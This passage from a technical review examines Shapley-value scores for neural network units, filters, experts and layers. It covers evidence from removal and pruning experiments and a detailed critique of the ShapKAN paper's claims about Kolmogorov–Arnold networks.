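Another option is to assume that only a few interactions matter and search for them directly. SPEX, introduced by Kang and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform to write v as a weighted sum of functions, one for each set of players. The function for a set T equals 1 or −1 and changes sign whenever a member of T is switched on or off. SPEX assumes that only a few of the 2ⁿ weights, or Fourier coefficients, are large and that these involve few players. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which coalitions to measure, so that the pattern of signs in the measurements identifies the players behind each large coefficient.

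On the film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.87 with about 118 coefficients, compared with 0.66 for the Banzhaf values. The gain was largest for questions that require combining facts from several sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX reached 0.87 and the Banzhaf values 0.38. SPEX needed about 28,000 runs for 37 to 92 players and 43,000 for 1,000 or more. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), under the subtitle *Tiered Evaluation*, grades SPEX as highly transferable but tested on only a handful of datasets.

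Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large group of players interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the last, learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to randomly chosen coalitions, then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

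Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The players were the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and v was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Measuring 5,000 random coalitions took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor. They did this for early, middle and late layers, and found that the share of v's variation due to interactions, especially between heads of the same layer, rose markedly with depth. They then used the fitted games to choose which heads to keep. Models pruned using the game with interactions were more accurate on the remaining questions than models pruned using an additive fit.

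Part of the interaction within layers may come from the removal rule. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero, then multiplied the layer's remaining output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. Suppose a layer has two heads that each contribute 1 to a sum. If one head is removed, multiplying by 2 brings the sum back to 2, so the heads look like perfect substitutes even though their contributions add. The rule was the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain the rise with depth by itself, but it makes the size of the interactions hard to interpret.

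Both methods can miss interactions among many units. If ten units are all needed for an output of 1, the game has a single nonzero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. A random coalition has less than one chance in a thousand of containing all ten, so a fit could have a small average error on random coalitions and still be wrong about the full layer, which is usually the case we care about most.

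### Do removals add up in real networks?

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) describe the most direct test on real networks in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They removed random sets of filters from image classifiers by setting the filters' weights to zero, and measured the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. For each image, they fitted one number per filter by ordinary regression and used sums of these numbers to predict the effect of removing new sets.

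| Network | Filters removed | Average correlation between predicted and true values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, numbers from single deletions | 5% | 0.34 |

The regression for ResNet-18 used sets of 10%, and the one for ResNet-50 used sets of 5%. Squaring the correlations suggests that an additive game explains roughly 55% of the variation for ResNet-18 and 42% for ResNet-50. This is impressive for networks with so many nonlinear steps, but much of the variation remains unexplained. Some of the remainder is estimation error, particularly for ResNet-50, where the regression estimated 22,720 numbers from 100,000 measurements. The best possible additive fit is therefore probably somewhat better than these figures suggest.

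In the last row, numbers from deleting one filter at a time explain only about 12% of the variation when 5% of the filters are missing. A filter's effect in the intact network therefore poorly predicts its effect in a slightly damaged one, which is a good reason to average over coalitions of some kind.

Shah and colleagues didn't include Shapley scores in the comparison, so these results don't show how well Shapley scores would predict the same removals. Prediction is easier with their own numbers, which come from coalitions with about as many filters missing as in the test. Shapley scores are computed from coalitions of every size, including networks with most of their filters off.

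A high correlation at one coalition size is also weaker evidence of additivity than it looks. Suppose half of a layer's 1,000 units contribute 1 each to a sum, the other half contribute 2 each, and the output is the square of the sum. Among coalitions missing 10% of the units, the sums differ so little that the square is almost linear in the sum, so an additive fit has a correlation close to 1. But half the layer produces about a quarter of the full output, whereas adding up its Shapley scores gives about half. To detect this, the test has to include coalitions of different sizes and report errors in the units of v, because correlation ignores errors of scale.

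### What to report with a set of scores

Most of the following figures come from runs that a Shapley calculation makes anyway:

- The removal rule, the value function, and the values of the empty and full layers.
- Each unit's score with its standard error, and separately the standard deviation of its marginal contributions. More orders shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation.
- Each unit's average contribution in the early, middle and late parts of the orders, next to the layer's average.
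- The noise in v, if different orders use different inputs.
- The error of the additive prediction on coalitions that played no part in computing the scores, for several coalition sizes. If the report gives R², it should also say how the coalitions were chosen.
- The pair scores of the most important units, or at least of those whose contributions vary most.
- The effect of deleting each highlighted unit from the full layer.

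For a large layer, the last two items may be feasible only for a few dozen units. If the scores will guide a specific decision, such as pruning a particular set of units, one more run with exactly those units removed is more useful than any general measure of additivity.

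## Checking scores by removing units: what the experiments show

Researchers who propose a score for units usually check it with a removal test. They sort the units by score, remove the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones together, and measure how well the network still works. If removing a few top-scoring units ruins the network's performance, but removing the same number of random units doesn't, the score can be used to find units that matter.

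### Rankings and amounts

A removal test uses only the order of the scores. Suppose three units score 50, 30 and 20. If we change the scores to 5, 4 and 3, the test removes the same units at each step and gives the same results. Success therefore supports the ranking, or at least which units rank highest and lowest, but not the sizes of the scores.

Testing the sizes takes a stricter comparison. In an additive game, removing a set K from the full layer N lowers v by exactly the sum of the scores in K:

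$$v(N)-v(N\setminus K)=\sum_{i\in K}\phi_i$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) applied this test to several gradient-based scores in a handwritten-digit classifier. It held neurons at their activation on a reference input and compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of their scores. A score can pass this test only if the effects of removing neurons are nearly additive. Most experiments with Shapley scores test only how the scores rank the neurons.

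### Correct scores can prune badly

Suppose units p and q each supply the same 10 points of accuracy, so that either is enough, and unit r supplies another 4. The Shapley scores are 5, 5 and 4. Deleting one unit at a time costs 0, 0 and 4. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) uses a similar pair to criticise single deletions, which give zero to both units even though the prediction depends on having one of them. But for pruning, the better ranking depends on how many units have to go:

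| Units to remove | Lowest Shapley score first | Lowest deletion cost first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | r, losing 4 | p, losing 0 | p, losing 0 |
| Two | r and p, losing 4 | p and q, losing 10 | p and r, losing 4 |

The best removal order is p, r, q. No score that satisfies symmetry can produce it, because p and q must get the same score, but one of them should be removed first and the other last. Recomputing the scores after each removal fixes this. After p is removed, q is worth 10 and r is worth 4, so either method removes r next.

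A Shapley ranking can do worse than other rankings in a removal test even when every Shapley value is computed exactly. It can also do better than them when its scores are poor estimates of how much each removal reduces the network's performance.

### Twenty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) got their best results in removal tests on Inception-v3. They used accuracy as the value function, replaced each removed filter's output with its average, and tested the ranking on 25,000 images not used for scoring. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

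They also looked for filters that matter to a single class, such as zebras or carousels. In the four classes they show, removing the filters with the highest Shapley scores hurt recognition of the class more than removing those with the largest weights, the strongest responses or the largest performance drop when removed alone. The network's overall accuracy stayed intact, partly because they had first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to it.

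Their most detailed comparison is with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients from input features to neurons:

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring overall accuracy down to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 filters for that class | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after repair, from 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
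| Filters removed to stop an attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on clean images afterwards, from 74% | 67% | 53.2% |

The carousel figures come from only 25 test images, so 20% and 64% mean 5 and 16 images. That is still a large difference, and Neuron Shapley did better in every row. But conductance needs gradients, so it can't use accuracy itself as its value function. Some of its disadvantage may come from that rather than from not averaging over coalitions. The comparison with single deletions is more informative about the effect of averaging, since both scores measure changes in accuracy.

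The face classifier predicted gender and made many more mistakes on Black women than on other groups. Ghorbani and Zou gave each filter a Shapley value for its effect on accuracy over a set of faces balanced by gender and race, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original data. Removing filters chosen by conductance helped less, even after 105 were removed, many more than the Shapley repair needed. Ghorbani and Zou held back half of the balanced images for testing, so this is good evidence that the repair worked.

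In the attack experiment, removing 16 filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Ghorbani and Zou point out that a new attack designed for the modified network would still succeed. Attacks built on other networks succeeded 37% less often on average.

None of these results requires the game to be nearly additive, and together they show that it is far from additive. In an additive game, removing a random 10% of the filters would lower accuracy by an average of 10% of the total, or about 7 points. In Inception-v3, removing that many eliminates almost all of the accuracy.

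The scores of the top filters must also be much smaller than the drop in accuracy from removing them. Removing the top 10 together lowers accuracy by 36 points, an average of 3.6 per filter. Suppose that removing any one of them lowers accuracy by 3.6 points whenever the network still works. If filters are removed in random order, the network still works when a given filter's turn comes only about one time in ten, so that filter's score would be about 0.36. The ten scores would add up to about 3.6 points, a tenth of the actual drop.

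Training can change how much a network depends on its top filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which made it slightly less accurate (95% instead of 98%) but more robust. It tolerated the loss of almost half its filters when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first, though removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined its accuracy.

### Retraining after each removal

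Stier and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons on handwritten digits for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then removed neurons in steps, training for two more epochs after each step to let the network recover. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each removal strategy.

At each step, their preferred strategy removes as many of the lowest-scoring neurons as it can while keeping the sum of the removed scores below 0.2, roughly a fifth of the total. They compared it with removing neurons at random and removing those with the smallest incoming weights. Nearly all strategies performed similarly when more than about twelve neurons were left. With fewer neurons, the Shapley strategy kept accuracy higher, and on average it needed 8 neurons to stay above 90%.

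Stier and colleagues conclude that other neurons can compensate for a removed one while the network has spare capacity. This conclusion is reasonable, but it limits what the test can show about the scores, since a removed neuron may have been very important before the others learned to compensate for it.

Stier and colleagues' baseline also makes their pruning results less impressive. Networks that started with 8 neurons and trained for 20 epochs averaged 92.0% accuracy, and those with 7 averaged 91.2%. So pruning from 40 neurons did not lead to a smaller network than training one directly. They argue that pruning finds the right size with less training than a search over many sizes, but this assumes that the Shapley scores take little computation.

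The advantage below twelve neurons doesn't depend on additivity, but the rule for choosing how many neurons to remove does, because it uses the sum of several scores to estimate what the network will lose. If that estimate is wrong, retraining can repair much of the damage before the next step.

Retraining may also make precise scores less necessary. In *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) pruned full-sized image networks using only 5 to 10 random orders per layer in their permutation method, then retrained the networks. They reduced VGG-16 from 15 million parameters to 3.7 million, and its error rose only from 5.36% to 5.67%. Their results on the larger ResNet-50 were closer to average. Their best model had an error of 25.20% with 58% of the computation removed, while a competing method, ResRep, had an error of 23.85% with 55% removed.

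### Redundancy between two parts of a layer

Dixit and colleagues removed both ends of the same ranking, which gives more information than removing only one. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, some with L1 or L2 regularisation (penalties on large weights) and some without. All were more than 90% accurate. They then removed either the 40 neurons with the highest scores or the other 160:

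| Training | Accuracy without the top 40 | Accuracy without the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| With L1 or L2 regularisation | Down to chance | Unchanged |
| Without regularisation | 50% | Slightly lower |

These two sets make up the whole layer, so we can check whether their contributions add. In an additive game, the accuracies of the two parts must sum to the accuracy of the full layer plus that of the empty layer. The regularised networks come close to this. The top 40 neurons alone match the full layer, and the other 160 do no better than chance. (Neurons within the top 40 may still interact.)

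Without regularisation, the top 40 neurons alone almost match the full layer's accuracy, but the other 160 still reach 50%, about 40 points above chance. The two groups' gains over chance therefore add up to more than the full layer's gain, because either group can supply roughly the same 40 points. Part of each neuron's score in this network is a share of accuracy that other neurons could also provide. The scores alone would not reveal this, and Dixit and colleagues say that individual contributions can't show redundancy.

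The experiments also compared the scores with the average size of a neuron's weights, which takes much less computation. The two correlated strongly under regularisation, especially L1, so weight size is a reasonable shortcut in those networks. In unregularised networks with up to 50 neurons, the correlation was close to zero, which makes weight size nearly useless as a substitute for the scores.

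Dixit and colleagues also clustered the filters of a face generator by which parts of the image they contributed to, and removed whole clusters. Removing a cluster for brown hair turned the people in the images blond, and removing one for teeth made them smile with closed lips, which Dixit and colleagues interpret as the network adapting to the removal. The change in hair colour can be explained more simply, because removing a contribution that darkens the hair leaves it lighter even in an additive game. It is harder to explain a realistic closed mouth as the old image minus a fixed set of pixel values.

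### Removing experts from Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues also scored all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. They sampled 1,000 random orders, which took just under nine days on one A100 processor.

One expert in the first layer had a high score on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points, from 87.8% to about 72%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. The seven are clearly dispensable when the eighth is present, but they may replace it when it is gone. Measuring accuracy with all eight removed would test this. If it were also about 72%, the seven would be contributing nothing in either case.

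They then tested the experts' arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in words, on which the full model was about 65% accurate:

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring expert | Slight increase |
| The 5 lowest | Loss of 4 points |
| The 70 lowest | Loss of 14 points |
| One high-scoring expert | About the same loss as for the 70 lowest |
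| The 40 highest | Down to zero |

Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts together can reveal a loss that their separate scores hide. If any one of the 70 could do a task worth 50 points on its own, each would score less than 1 point, but removing them all would lose all 50 points. The actual loss was 14 points, so nothing that valuable depended on this group alone.

The ranking found influential experts even though the scores came from plain sums and the test used word problems. This success doesn't depend on additivity, and the pattern of losses doesn't fit an additive game with these scores. In such a game, removing experts from the lowest score up should cause a loss at least as large each time as the one before. Instead, the first five removals caused an average loss of 0.8 points each, and the next 65 caused about 0.15 each. Interactions could explain this, but so could the change of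 task or measurement noise.

### Whole layers of language models

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) treats whole attention and feed-forward layers as the players. The three highest-scoring layers held 29.1% of the total score in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. Removing one of these "cornerstone" layers could lower a model's performance to the level of guessing, while removing one of the other layers usually lowered performance only slightly.

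Removing a layer with a tenth of the total score can therefore reduce the model to chance accuracy. On a yes-or-no task where the model is 80% accurate, such a layer would score 3 points, but removing it would lower accuracy by 30 points. In an additive game, removing it would lower accuracy by only 3 points.

The finding that removing high-scoring layers badly damages the model is weaker support for the ranking than it seems. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores by removing at most four layers at a time, so a layer that ruins the model when deleted alone was very likely to score highly.

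Ding and colleagues used their layer scores to prune LLaMA-2-7B without retraining. They compared the results with two cheaper methods. ShortGPT scores a layer by how similar its output is to its input. SLEB removes one layer at a time and updates the scores after each removal. Perplexity on the WikiText2 texts (lower is better) was:

| Layers removed, out of 32 | Ding and colleagues | SLEB | ShortGPT |
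|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 38.1 | 58.1 | 158.0 |

The advantage over SLEB at nine layers seems reliable, because perplexity stayed between 24.6 and 25.8 when Ding and colleagues scored the layers using other texts, or more of them. The advantage at twelve layers is less reliable. The perplexity of 38.1 comes from scores based on 10 short texts. With 50 texts it was 52.1, and with 100 it was 61.9, which is worse than SLEB.

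The methods differed much less in accuracy on nine benchmarks than in perplexity. With three layers removed, Shortened-LLaMA, another method that needs little compute, did best at 58.2%, against 57.8% for Ding and colleagues' method. With twelve removed, their method averaged 39.5%, ShortGPT 39.1% and SLEB 38.1%. Their method and ShortGPT therefore differed fourfold in perplexity but by less than half a percentage point in accuracy.

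This approach doesn't need an additive game, and in one it would have little advantage over single deletions. Ding and colleagues found that deleting layer 27 alone did less damage than deleting layer 11 alone, but deleting layers 10 and 11 together did less damage than deleting layers 10 and 27. The difference in perplexity between the two pairs was tiny (15.43 against 15.45), but no additive game can produce such a reversal. Measuring performance on a different scale wouldn't remove the reversal, because it can't change which of two networks is better.

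The choice of coalitions also changed the result. Pruning twelve layers gave a perplexity of 38.1 when the coalitions kept 18 to 30 layers, but 115.6 when they were completely random and so usually kept about half the layers. If layers contributed additively, coalition size would not affect their exact scores. Some of the gap probably comes from estimation error, since the surrogate model has to learn from many badly damaged networks. Even so, the scores that worked best for pruning departed from the Shapley value's equal weighting of all coalition sizes.

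### Pruning experts with and without coalitions

Zhang's SHAPE, which scores experts from the router's selections, faced stronger competition. EASY-EP scores experts one at a time but takes the target task into account. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 82.92% before pruning, was:

| Method | 20% of experts removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.42% | 28.76% |
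| How often the router selects the expert | 72.16% | 57.33% |
| EASY-EP | 82.35% | 79.05% |
| SHAPE | 82.43% | 81.31% |

Both methods easily beat random removal, but they perform almost equally at 20%. At 40%, most of SHAPE's lead comes from one benchmark, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 67.68% and EASY-EP scored 53.12%. On the other six, SHAPE averaged 83.6% and EASY-EP 83.4%. SHAPE's GPQA score is also 9 points higher than the unpruned model's, so that result would be worth repeating before drawing conclusions from it.

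These results give only weak support for Zhang's argument that methods like EASY-EP are limited because they treat experts as largely independent. SHAPE also uses a different rule for how many experts to keep in each layer. When Zhang kept the scores but took the same number from every layer, the average at 40% fell to 79.58%, close to EASY-EP's. The comparison doesn't test additivity, because SHAPE's value function doesn't measure performance.

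### How good can a ranking be?

In a small enough layer, we can compare a ranking of units with the best possible choice. Adamczewski and colleagues did this for two convolutional layers of a small digit classifier, with 10 and 20 units. They measured accuracy to find the best sets of one to five units to keep and the best sets to remove, then measured how much each ranking's choices overlapped with these sets. An overlap of 1 means the choices were identical at every set size.

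| Task | Single deletion | Sampled Shapley | Exact Shapley | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, which to keep | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.874 |
| 10 units, which to remove | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.944 | 1 |
| 20 units, which to keep | 0.332 | 0.452 | not computed | 0.6 |
| 20 units, which to remove | 0.330 | 0.372 | not computed | 0.74 |

In the smaller layer, deleting each unit once worked about as well as computing exact Shapley values. In the larger one, sampled Shapley scores worked better, particularly for choosing which units to keep. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that larger layers have more redundancy, which single deletions miss. This is plausible, but two layers of one network are too few to establish a trend.

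The last column tests additivity. In an additive game, the best units to keep are those with the highest scores, so one ranking gives a best set of every size. In three of the four rows, even the best possible ranking falls short of 1. This can happen because, for example, the best pair of units need not include the best single unit. More accurate Shapley scores could not close this gap, because they would still rank the units in one fixed order.

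For pruning, a sensible baseline is therefore to delete one unit at a time and retest all the remaining units after each deletion. Removing 12 of 32 layers this way takes 318 evaluations, compared with the 8,000 that Ding and colleagues used to train their surrogate. But this baseline misses pairs of units that are worth removing together if removing either one alone does serious damage. If a Shapley ranking beats the baseline on data not used for scoring, averaging over coalitions has probably captured interactions that one-at-a-time deletion missed.

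## Judging a published claim: ShapKAN and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Fan and colleagues presented ShapKAN at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They base their case for Shapley scores on addition. Their main test networks are small enough to analyse by hand, so we can compare the argument with the results step by step.

### Curves on the connections, sums at the nodes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, moved a network's nonlinear functions from the units to the connections. Each connection, or edge, of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has its own learned curve $f_{ji}$, and each unit, or node, only adds up what arrives:

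$$x_j=\sum_i f_{ji}(x_i)$$

The curves are splines, which are smooth curves joined from short polynomial pieces. Training adjusts their shapes.

The name refers to a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They proved that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. For example, a KAN can divide two positive numbers by computing exp(log x − log y). It can multiply two numbers with two nodes, one holding x + y and the other x − y, because

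$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

KANs appeal to scientists because a small one can sometimes be read as a formula. On a problem in knot theory, a KAN trained by Liu and colleagues reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, while an ordinary network with about 300,000 had reached 78%. A formula is readable only if few nodes remain, so pruning matters more for KANs than for most networks.

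### The argument and the algorithm

Fan and colleagues use these nested sums to argue for a cooperative game whose players are the nodes of one layer. The value v(S) is the network's average output when each node in the next layer adds up only the curves from nodes in S. Removing a node therefore deletes the whole output of its curves. Setting the node to zero would instead leave each curve's value at input zero in the sum.

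The pruning algorithm works upwards from the first hidden layer:

1. Compute the Shapley score of every node in the layer, exactly if there are fewer than eight nodes and from sampled orders otherwise.
2. Remove the low-scoring nodes. The user can set a minimum share of the layer's total, a minimum score or the number of nodes to remove.
3. Move up one layer and score its nodes in the network as already pruned.

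Fan and colleagues don't score the input features, because removing those raises the separate problem of modelling missing inputs.

### With one hidden layer, the score is an average

For the four synthetic functions in the paper, the networks have five hidden nodes and one output. The output is the sum of five curves, one per hidden node, so the game is additive. By the derivation for plain sums, each Shapley score is the average of one curve over the data:

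$$\phi_i=E[f_i(h_i)]$$

An exact Shapley calculation evaluates 32 coalitions to find five averages that one pass through the data would give. The synthetic experiments therefore compare the average of a curve with the default KAN score. They can't show whether averaging over coalitions helps, because it has no effect in these networks.

In the multiplication network above, if x and y are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the curve on x + y averages 1/6 and the curve on x − y averages −1/6. Both nodes are essential, since deleting either leaves a square instead of a product. But Fan and colleagues define threshold pruning as removing every node whose Shapley value is below the threshold. With any positive threshold up to 1/6, that rule deletes the x − y node and keeps the x + y node. Their share-based rule uses absolute values and would keep both.

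### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, further curves act on the sums. Suppose two nodes send 1 and 2 to a node in the next layer, and the curve after that node is the exponential function. The output is e³ = 20.09 with both nodes, 2.72 with only the first, 7.39 with only the second and 1 with neither. The pair has a dividend of 10.98, more than half of the full output, and the nodes' scores are 7.21 and 11.88. The Shapley value splits this dividend between the nodes, which an average of curves can't do, but the dividend exists only because the game is no longer additive.

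The scores add up to 19.09, which is the full output minus the 1 that remains when the layer is empty. Fan and colleagues state that removing all the nodes gives an empty model, so that v(∅) = 0. That holds for the last hidden layer, where nothing follows the sum. In earlier layers, the empty sum of zero still passes through later learned curves, which need not map zero to zero.

If a program inserts 0 instead of measuring v(∅), the first node to join in each order is credited with v(∅) on top of its own contribution. Each of n nodes joins first in 1/n of the orders, so every score shifts by v(∅)/n. In the exponential example, both scores rise by 0.5. The shift preserves the ranking by signed score but violates the null player axiom, because a node that contributes nothing now scores v(∅)/n. The ranking by absolute score can change. For example, a shift of −0.1 turns 0.3 and −0.2 into 0.2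 and −0.3.

Fan and colleagues also expect ShapKAN to carry over to the newer design in *KAN 2.0* (2024), because they think that design preserves the additive property. But the design adds nodes that multiply two sums, and the sums inside a product don't make the game additive.

### Does a shift leave the scores alone?

The paper's title calls the scores shift-invariant. If a shift means relabelling the same inputs, the claim is true, but the property is easy to satisfy. Adding 10 to every input and sliding each first-layer curve 10 units to the right leaves every number inside the network unchanged. The ShapKAN scores therefore stay the same, as does any other score computed from those numbers.

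The experiments test a harder case, in which the network stays fixed and the inputs come from a different range. A score that is an average over data has no reason to stay constant then. Suppose two hidden nodes pass on one input each, with curves x and x², and the inputs are uniform over the range:

| Range | Average of x | Average of x² | Average size of x | Average size of x² | Standard deviation of x | Standard deviation of x² |
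|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| [0, 1] | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| [−1, 0] | −1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The averages are the ShapKAN scores. The node with curve x goes from useless to most important when the range changes from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], and drops to last place on [−1, 0] if we keep the sign. The average size, which the original KAN pruning method uses, doesn't change. This example favours the average size and others would favour the average, but one counterexample is enough to show that invariance doesn't hold in general.

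The multiplication network, which computes the paper's first test function, is another example. On [0, 1] the two scores are 7/24 and −1/24, so the first node's share of the absolute total rises from 50% to 87.5%.

Invariance may not be desirable. A node can matter a lot on one range and hardly at all on another, and a score meant to describe the network's behaviour on particular data should reflect that.

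### What the published scores show

Fan and colleagues trained their networks on inputs between −1 and 1, then scored the nodes on that range and on each half of it. The table lists the highest-scoring node, using the paper's numbering from 0 to 4. J₀ is a Bessel function, an oscillation that gradually dies away.

| Function | Top ShapKAN node, and its share on [−1, 1], [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | Top node by the default score on the same ranges |
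|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Node 1: 49%, 55%, 55% | 1, 0, 0 |
| exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²) | Node 0: 53%, 46%, 59% | 0, 0, 0 |
| tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)) | Node 0: 62%, 45%, 59% | 0, 0, 2 |
| exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²) | Node 2: 45%, 53%, 38% | 1, 2, 3 |

The ShapKAN ranking is clearly steadier. Its second-placed node is also the same on all three ranges for every function. Nodes lower in the ranking move more. Across the three ranges, one node in the Bessel network has 7%, 14% and 2% of the total, and one in the tanh network has 1%, 12% and 9%. It is fair to call the ranking more stable in these four networks, but not shift-invariant.

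However, the table in the paper exaggerates the default method's instability. Fan and colleagues describe all the scores as percentages, but the default scores add up to between 132% and 175% on the two half-ranges. Their main example of fluctuation is a node in the Bessel network whose score goes from 13% to 27% and 32%. If we rescale each set of scores to total 100%, it goes from 13% to 17% and 20%. Rescaling doesn't affect the rankings, so the advantage in the table above remains.

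The scores are averages over 50 runs, with standard deviations mostly around a percentage point or less. Averaging node by node makes sense only if node 1 is the same node in every run. Nodes don't correspond in this way across networks trained from different initial weights, so the runs probably shared a trained network or at least the same initial weights. If so, the small deviations reflect differences in the data used to compute the scores, and give little idea of how much the scores would differ after a fresh training run.

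### Cancelling constants

There is also a less welcome explanation for the stability. On [−1, 1] the product x₁x₂ averages zero, so by efficiency the five signed scores must add up to about zero. The published shares (27%, 49%, 14%, 1% and 9%) are all positive and add up to 100%, so they must come from absolute values. For the signed scores to cancel, node 1 (49%) must have the opposite sign to nodes 0, 2 and 4 (50% together).

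On the half-ranges, with the same signs, the positive scores exceed the negative ones by about an eighth of the absolute total. If the inputs are uniform, the product averages 1/4 there, so the absolute scores add up to about 2. That is eight times the average output, so most of it must cancel between nodes. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures, but it suggests that the scores consist largely of constants that one curve adds and another subtracts.

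Such constants would make the shares look stable. If we add 5 to the earlier curve x and subtract 5 from x², the network computes the same function as before, but the first node's share of the absolute total is now 52% on [−1, 1], 54% on [0, 1] and 49% on [−1, 0]. Without the constants, its share was 0% on the full range and 60% on the other two.

One could check whether this happened by centring the curves, so that each averages zero on the training range, and scoring the nodes again on the half-ranges. If the rankings became unstable, the constants had been keeping them steady.

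### A sampling error that shouldn't exist

Fan and colleagues also compare sampled scores with exact ones on the synthetic functions. They report that the error falls rapidly as they sample more orders, and that the ranking stabilizes early. But if v is the average output defined in the paper and every coalition is evaluated on the same data, one order gives the exact scores for these networks, so the only error should be from rounding.

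The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The program may have run different coalitions on different data, which would add noise to each marginal contribution, or it may have used a different value function. Squared error would make plain sampling inexact, but Fan and colleagues plot convergence for the paired version too. Squared error wouldn't explain an error there, because an order and its reverse together give exact values for pairwise interactions. Setting removed nodes to zero, instead of deleting their curves' outputs, wouldn't explain it either, because the game would still be additive. Running the program with a single order on a fixed batch, and checking whether each score equals the average of its curve, would narrow down the cause.

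### Pruning the synthetic networks

To test the rankings, Fan and colleagues removed the same number of nodes by each method and retrained the networks. The test errors are root-mean-square errors, with standard deviations over the runs:

| Function | Nodes kept by the default method | Test error | Nodes kept by ShapKAN | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 and 2 | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0 and 1 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
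| exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²) | 0 and 1 | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0 and 4 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
| tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)) | 0 and 2 | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0 and 4 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²) | 1 | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 2 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

ShapKAN has the lower error on all four functions, by 44%, 4%, 16% and 1%. The last three gaps are smaller than the default method's standard deviation, though averaging over many runs can still reveal gaps of that size. The larger limitation is that the table tests only four pruning decisions, one for each function, and more runs don't add to that number.

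Two of those four depend on how one reads the default scores. Fan and colleagues say they kept the nodes that the default method consistently ranked as important. For the product, they kept nodes 1 and 2, although the default method ranked nodes 0 and 1 highest on both half-ranges. Averaging the default scores over the three ranges would also have selected nodes 0 and 1, as ShapKAN did. For the last function, the same averaging would have selected node 2, which ShapKAN also chose. The default choices in the table match the scores on [−1, 1] alone. Using the training range is reasonable, but then the largest gap in the table is little evidence of how the two methods handle shifted data.

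Liu and colleagues use the last function as their example of one that a KAN with a single hidden node can express. Both pruned networks have that shape, but their errors are above 0.6 for a function whose values lie between about 0.4 and 7.4. Neither network learned the function well after pruning, so the 0.007 difference between their errors is weak evidence about which node mattered.

With five nodes, there are only ten ways to keep two and five ways to keep one. Retraining all fifteen pruned networks would show whether ShapKAN found the best choice, and how much the choice still matters after retraining.

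### Recovering formulas

For a method aimed at science, recovering the right formula is arguably a better test than a small difference in error. Fan and colleagues pruned networks using scores from a shifted range, then matched each remaining curve to a familiar function such as a square or a sine.

ShapKAN did better on two of the four functions. On the product, its pruned network led to x₁x₂ plus a small constant, while the default method led to a formula with an exponential and no product. On the tanh function, ShapKAN's network recovered three fourth powers and the tanh. The default method's network gave two fourth powers, a poorly fitting sine, and a square in place of the tanh.

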